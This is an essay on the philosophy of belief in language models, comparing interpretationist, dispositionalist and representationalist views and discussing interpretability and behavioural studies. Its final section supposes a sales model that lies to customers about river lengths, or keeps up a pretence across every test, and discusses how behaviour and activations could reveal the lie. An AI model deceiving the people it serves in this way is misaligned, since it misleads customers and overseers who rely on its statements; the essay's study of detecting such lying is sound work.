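Nobody has yet done the experiments that would identify the river model's belief among its activations. Under two philosophical theories, people can say that the model believes the Danube is longer without those experiments. According to interpretationism (or interpretivism), a system has a belief if attributing the belief explains its behaviour well. According to dispositionalism, it has the belief if it has the right pattern of dispositions.

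### Belief as a pattern in what a system does

Someone playing chess against a computer can guess that it will move its queen out of danger without knowing anything about its program, because a player who wanted to win and saw the threat would do so. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) explains that Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if explaining its behaviour in terms of them is fruitful. He thought such explanations work because they pick out a real pattern, so beliefs are not merely useful fictions. Someone who followed only the currents in the computer would miss this pattern.

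Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Suppose a customer wants a cruise on the longer of two rivers, and a model recommends the Danube. The recommendation serves her wish only if the Danube is longer, so we can explain it by saying that the model wants to serve her and believes the Danube is longer, without mentioning activations.

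Donald Davidson argued that we can't interpret anyone without assuming they have beliefs and desires. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* imagines aliens who feel no hunger, nausea or pain. We could describe them without those words, but we could hardly recognise them as intelligent without attributing some beliefs, desires and intentions to them. Davidson thought each particular belief is a physical event, but his theory doesn't require everyone who shares a belief to share a neural property.

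Interpretationists have borderline cases too, because an attribution has to predict behaviour well enough and no rule specifies how well that is. Geraldine's case is slightly different, because two conflicting attributions each predict only part of her day. "She believes that her son doesn't smoke marijuana" predicts what she says at lunch, and "She believes that he does" predicts what she does when he comes home late. For an interpretationist, nothing in her brain could make either attribution the correct one. A supervaluationist could make "well enough" exact in many ways, but the cut-offs would apply to the success of predictions, not to activations.

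Schwitzgebel, the main defender of dispositionalism here, compares believing something to having a hot temper. Hot-tempered people flare up at small provocations, are slow to cool off and quickly show frustration. In his view, having a hot temper is just fitting this description well enough. A man who rarely flares up but then stays angry for a week fits part of it. We can describe him completely without deciding whether he is hot-tempered, and nobody expects a brain scan to decide it. Schwitzgebel says the same about in-between cases of belief. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* extends his account to all attitudes, including intending.

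Moore and Botterill (2023) report in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Schwitzgebel calls his account of belief superficial because it identifies belief with surface patterns. Deep accounts identify it with whatever causes those patterns. Schwitzgebel thinks in-between cases favour the superficial account, since a representation seems to be either present or absent while belief comes in degrees. Moore and Botterill reject his account and call this only an "alleged advantage". His point has some force against the idea that believing something means having a sentence stored in one's head, but less for neural networks, where a representation can be weak, or can guide a model's answers but not its plans.

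Both theories are compatible with supervenience, since a model's dispositions come from its weights. But neither theory requires two models with the same belief to have any neural property in common.

### Whether a mechanistic description refutes an attribution

People who deny that language models believe anything often point to how the models work. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, for example, called a language model "just a statistical algorithm" that doesn't think. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* replies that a complete description at one level doesn't make a description at another level false.

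The reply relies on the cognitive scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of description. We can describe what our sense of temperature is for (noticing when it is too hot or too cold), the procedure it uses (comparing signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive nerve cells), and the nerves and brain regions that carry out the procedure. These descriptions can all be true because they explain different things. "It predicts the next word" describes the river model's task, and a description of its activations explains how it performs that task. Neither implies that the model has no beliefs. If either did, a complete description of Geraldine's neurons would imply that she has none, which only an eliminativist would accept.

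The way a task is done can still rule out some attributions. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, but they do well on tasks that most people do by imagining an object rotating. We conclude that they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of it, because "mental imagery" implies a particular way of doing the task. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls such concepts deep, and classes belief and desire as shallow because they don't imply a particular mechanism.

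The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs require internal representations with a particular structure, so a system that lacked them would have no beliefs even if it behaved exactly like a believer. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that the right concept depends on what we want to classify. For example, light-sensitive cells in vertebrates respond to light with the opposite electrical change from those in some insects and molluscs. A biologist who studies only vertebrate vision can include the vertebrate mechanism in her definition of such a cell, but one who studies vision in all animals needs a broader definition. This is a good reason to adopt a broad concept of belief, but it isn't evidence that people already have one, so the proposal is closer to explication than to a discovery about the everyday word.

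A model's training can weaken the evidence for attributing a belief to it without showing that the attribution is false. Anthropic once let a Claude model run a vending machine in its offices, and the model said it would deliver goods itself, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". People often write about what they wear, feel and intend, so a model trained on their texts will probably produce such remarks whether or not they are true of it. For the same reason, a model's statement "I believe that the Danube is longer" is weak evidence that it believes this, and the way it plans a cruise is better evidence.

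### Friedman and Duede's objection to looking inside

Researchers who look for beliefs in activations usually begin with a list of what beliefs do. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, state the rule behind this work:

If a candidate state R meets only F_B, we can conclude that it is a belief; if it meets only F_D, a desire; and if it meets only F_I, an intention.

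Each F is a list of the features and functions typical of one attitude. For F_B, the list for belief, a researcher might use Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The rule does not classify a state that fits two of the lists.

Friedman and Duede's main objection about belief is that other states can also meet F_B. Michael Bratman distinguished believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for a practical purpose. A captain who thinks his ship will probably fit under a bridge may still accept that it won't, and wait for the water to fall. Acceptances guide action, concern all sorts of subjects and have to fit together to some extent, just as beliefs do. But what the captain accepts depends on what he could lose. If only a flagpole were at risk, he might sail on with the same evidence about the bridge. A probe fitted to true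 and false sentences can't distinguish the two states, because the stakes don't vary between those sentences.

The probes' results also depend on the concepts researchers choose. In work on the board game Othello, the results differed greatly depending on whether researchers classified the squares by colour or relative to the player whose turn it was. Friedman and Duede worry that probes for truth are equally sensitive to the choice of concept.

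For desire, Friedman and Duede consider eight features that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. For example, something that desires an outcome tends to act in ways it believes will bring the outcome about, attend to reasons for it, and notice information that bears on it. A system needs only enough of these features to count as desiring something, so "desires" is vague in the same way as "believes" on Schwitzgebel's account. Researchers could look for some of the features in activations. They could also offer the model several options, some bearing on its survival, and see which it chooses. Friedman and Duede conclude that even perfect access to a model's insides may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what it desires.

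Friedman and Duede take their case about intention from a study by Williams, who looked for signs of commitment in poems. When a model seemed to have settled on "hat" as the last word of a line, the alternative "cat" often still influenced the earlier words. Williams took this as evidence against commitment. Friedman and Duede point out that people often make a plan B and choose a plan A that keeps it open. Someone driving to catch a train may take the road that passes the bus station, in case the train is cancelled. The influence of "cat" could therefore be a sign of weak commitment or of sensible planning.

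These cases show that researchers have examined internal states in too few situations. They could read a probe while varying the evidence and the stakes, and Lampinen and colleagues followed one through a changing conversation. Friedman and Duede accept part of this. They want to keep the internal methods but start with behaviour and use it to decide what to look for inside the network.

Friedman and Duede call their alternative ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis. It treats a language model as a participant in conversations, which are its environment. Researchers vary the model's training, standing instructions, prompts, tools and access to earlier conversation, and record its responses and actions. The tests should be severe enough that a model without the ability in question would almost certainly fail. In one study that Friedman and Duede recommend, Geng and colleagues (2025)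 asked models about issues such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models' answers and choices both changed after they had debated or read about such an issue. Friedman and Duede note that we can report this result without saying that the models believe anything. They set aside whether language models have mental states, so they are not offering a rival to Dennett's theory.

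They also warn that a model's behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, so they are content with slow progress. But people attribute beliefs largely to predict what someone will do in a new context. If such predictions always failed for language models, "believes" would not be a projectable predicate for them.

### Sixteen questions about the same fact

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested predictions of this kind in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They cite Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's interpretationist definition, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

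They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. Each case had one unknown fact: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average.

For each case, the researchers asked a model sixteen separate questions, three about how likely the fact was and thirteen requiring a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of the decisions came with instructions, which expressed the same four cut-offs in three ways. For example, the researchers could tell the model to act if the probability was above 10 per cent, say that a missed case was nine times as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that won nine points if the fact held and lost one point if it didn't. Someone who maximises the expected result would make the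 same decision under all three.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers in a case. They interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision j, they used the formula

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

Here logit(z) is the natural logarithm of z/(1 − z). The researchers estimated α and β for each decision from other cases. With the invented values α = 6.6 and β = 3, a model would order the test 10 per cent of the time if z were 0.05, about half the time if z were 0.1, and 92 per cent of the time if z were 0.2.

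The formula is deliberately simple, so raising z can only make a particular decision steadily more likely or steadily less likely. If researchers could decode z in any way they liked, one number could encode any behaviour, just as an unrestricted map can match almost any algorithm to a network.

They then estimated z from a model's answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate for an area or a form of instruction that the researchers hadn't used to fit the formula. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. When the researchers asked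 the best models for a probability, that one answer achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers together.

The weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was presented as a bet. They didn't apply the cut-offs in their instructions, but their answers still varied with one hidden number, so Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that these models lack beliefs.

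They also had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A belief inferred in this way therefore belongs partly to the model and partly to a particular conversation, and the experiment doesn't show whether the believer is the model or the conversation.

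Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting how capable models behave in such settings. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also leave open whether beliefs require a particular kind of internal state, and warn against assuming that language models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do. Every question concerned a single decision about a yes-or-no fact, so the results may not extend to longer tasks.

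The sceptic could point to a kidney-risk calculator. It works out one number from a patient's age and blood pressure and compares it with a cut-off for each decision, so the number predicts its decisions perfectly. Few people besides Dennett would say that it believes the patient is ill. Unlike the calculator, the language models also made predictable decisions about werewolves and experiments. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* makes a similar point about chess computers, whose "beliefs" concern only chess, while those of a language model cover almost everything people write about and can combine to produce new conclusions. But there is no exact number of subjects that a system must cover to count as having beliefs.

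### Block's table machine

Goldstein and Levinstein think behaviour is only part of what matters. They point out that nearly every theory of belief and desire involves both internal representations and dispositions to act. Representationalists, for example, require an internal state that represents the fact and has the right effects.

Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and result from a selection process such as training. They argue that language models meet all five, but they are less sure that the models have dispositions to act. Coding agents now carry out long plans, but users set their goals, and the agents generally start each session without memories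 of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle the question more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can examine everything inside a model.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block gave the best-known argument that a system's internal processing matters. He argued that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently. He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a user types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins exactly as the current one has and prints the next line. It answers as an intelligent person would, but the intelligence seems to be the programmers'. When it states a fact, it seems to have only a table entry for that fact, not a belief.

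Nobody could build this machine. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, a conversation of 1,000 words could go in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Real networks have to generalise instead of storing every answer. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. At first it memorised the sums in its training set and got few others right. Later it learned a general method and discarded the memorised answers. This change would have shown in its answers to new sums, but not in its answers to the training sums.

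An interpretationist can say that this network's internal workings mattered only because they affected its answers to new questions. That explains why we are unlikely to mistake a memorising network for one that can add, but it doesn't answer Block's argument, because his two systems would give the same answers even to new questions.

Dennett could accept that the table machine has beliefs. He described himself as "gladly paying the price of a few recalcitrant intuitions" for a more general theory. Other interpretationists could say that the best explanation of the machine's answers mentions the programmers' beliefs, just as the best explanation of Egan's remote-controlled robot mentions the Martians'. This answer is more attractive, but it makes belief depend on both the behaviour and its source. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of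 its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

Schwitzgebel can instead deny that the table machine clearly believes anything, without identifying belief with an internal representation. The machine seems to match only the part of his stereotypes about outward behavior, not the part about conscious experience.

Block also points out that we often describe behaviour in terms that already assume a mental cause. The same movements could be a throw or a dance to shake off ants. Similarly, calling a model's output a bet or a decision involves interpreting it.

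### When a model says what it doesn't believe

Suppose a cruise company wants to fill its ships on the Rhine, and its sales model tells customers that the Rhine is longer than the Danube. When the model orders fuel for ships that travel the whole length of each river, it orders more for the Danube. The best explanation of both the sales talk and the fuel orders is that the model believes the Danube is longer and wants to sell cruises on the Rhine. An interpretationist can therefore conclude that the model is lying without using a probe.

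A dispositionalist can reach the same conclusion by asking how much of the stereotype the exception affects. Joe, who hides his beer from his guests, still matches the rest of the stereotype and will go to the fridge after they leave. Similarly, a language model that always wants to please the user, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest one might, could say different things in different conversations without changing its beliefs.

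This method works only if the model's behaviour somewhere reveals what it really believes. If a model kept up the same pretence in all sixteen of Smolin and Wilder's questions, their method would treat the pretence as its belief. More generally, suppose a model gets every comparison between rivers the wrong way round, whatever the task. Its behaviour would not show whether it knows the truth and wants to deceive or has false beliefs and wants to be honest.

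When a model gives false answers to questions comparing rivers, its activations might help show whether it is lying or mistaken. Suppose that its early layers mark the true comparisons as true, a later layer reverses the marks, and the model answers correctly when a researcher disables that layer. This would suggest that the model is lying. A model that had learned about rivers only from an archive of reversed comparisons would probably mark the false ones as true in all its layers.

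An interpretationist can use this evidence to predict what the model would do in an untested situation, such as one where deception would gain it nothing. If the model told the truth there, the interpretationist and the representationalist would agree that it had been lying. They would disagree if no situation could make the intact model act on the truth. In that case, a representationalist could still say that the early layers contain its real belief, but an interpretationist who considered only behaviour would have to say there is no fact about whether it is lying.
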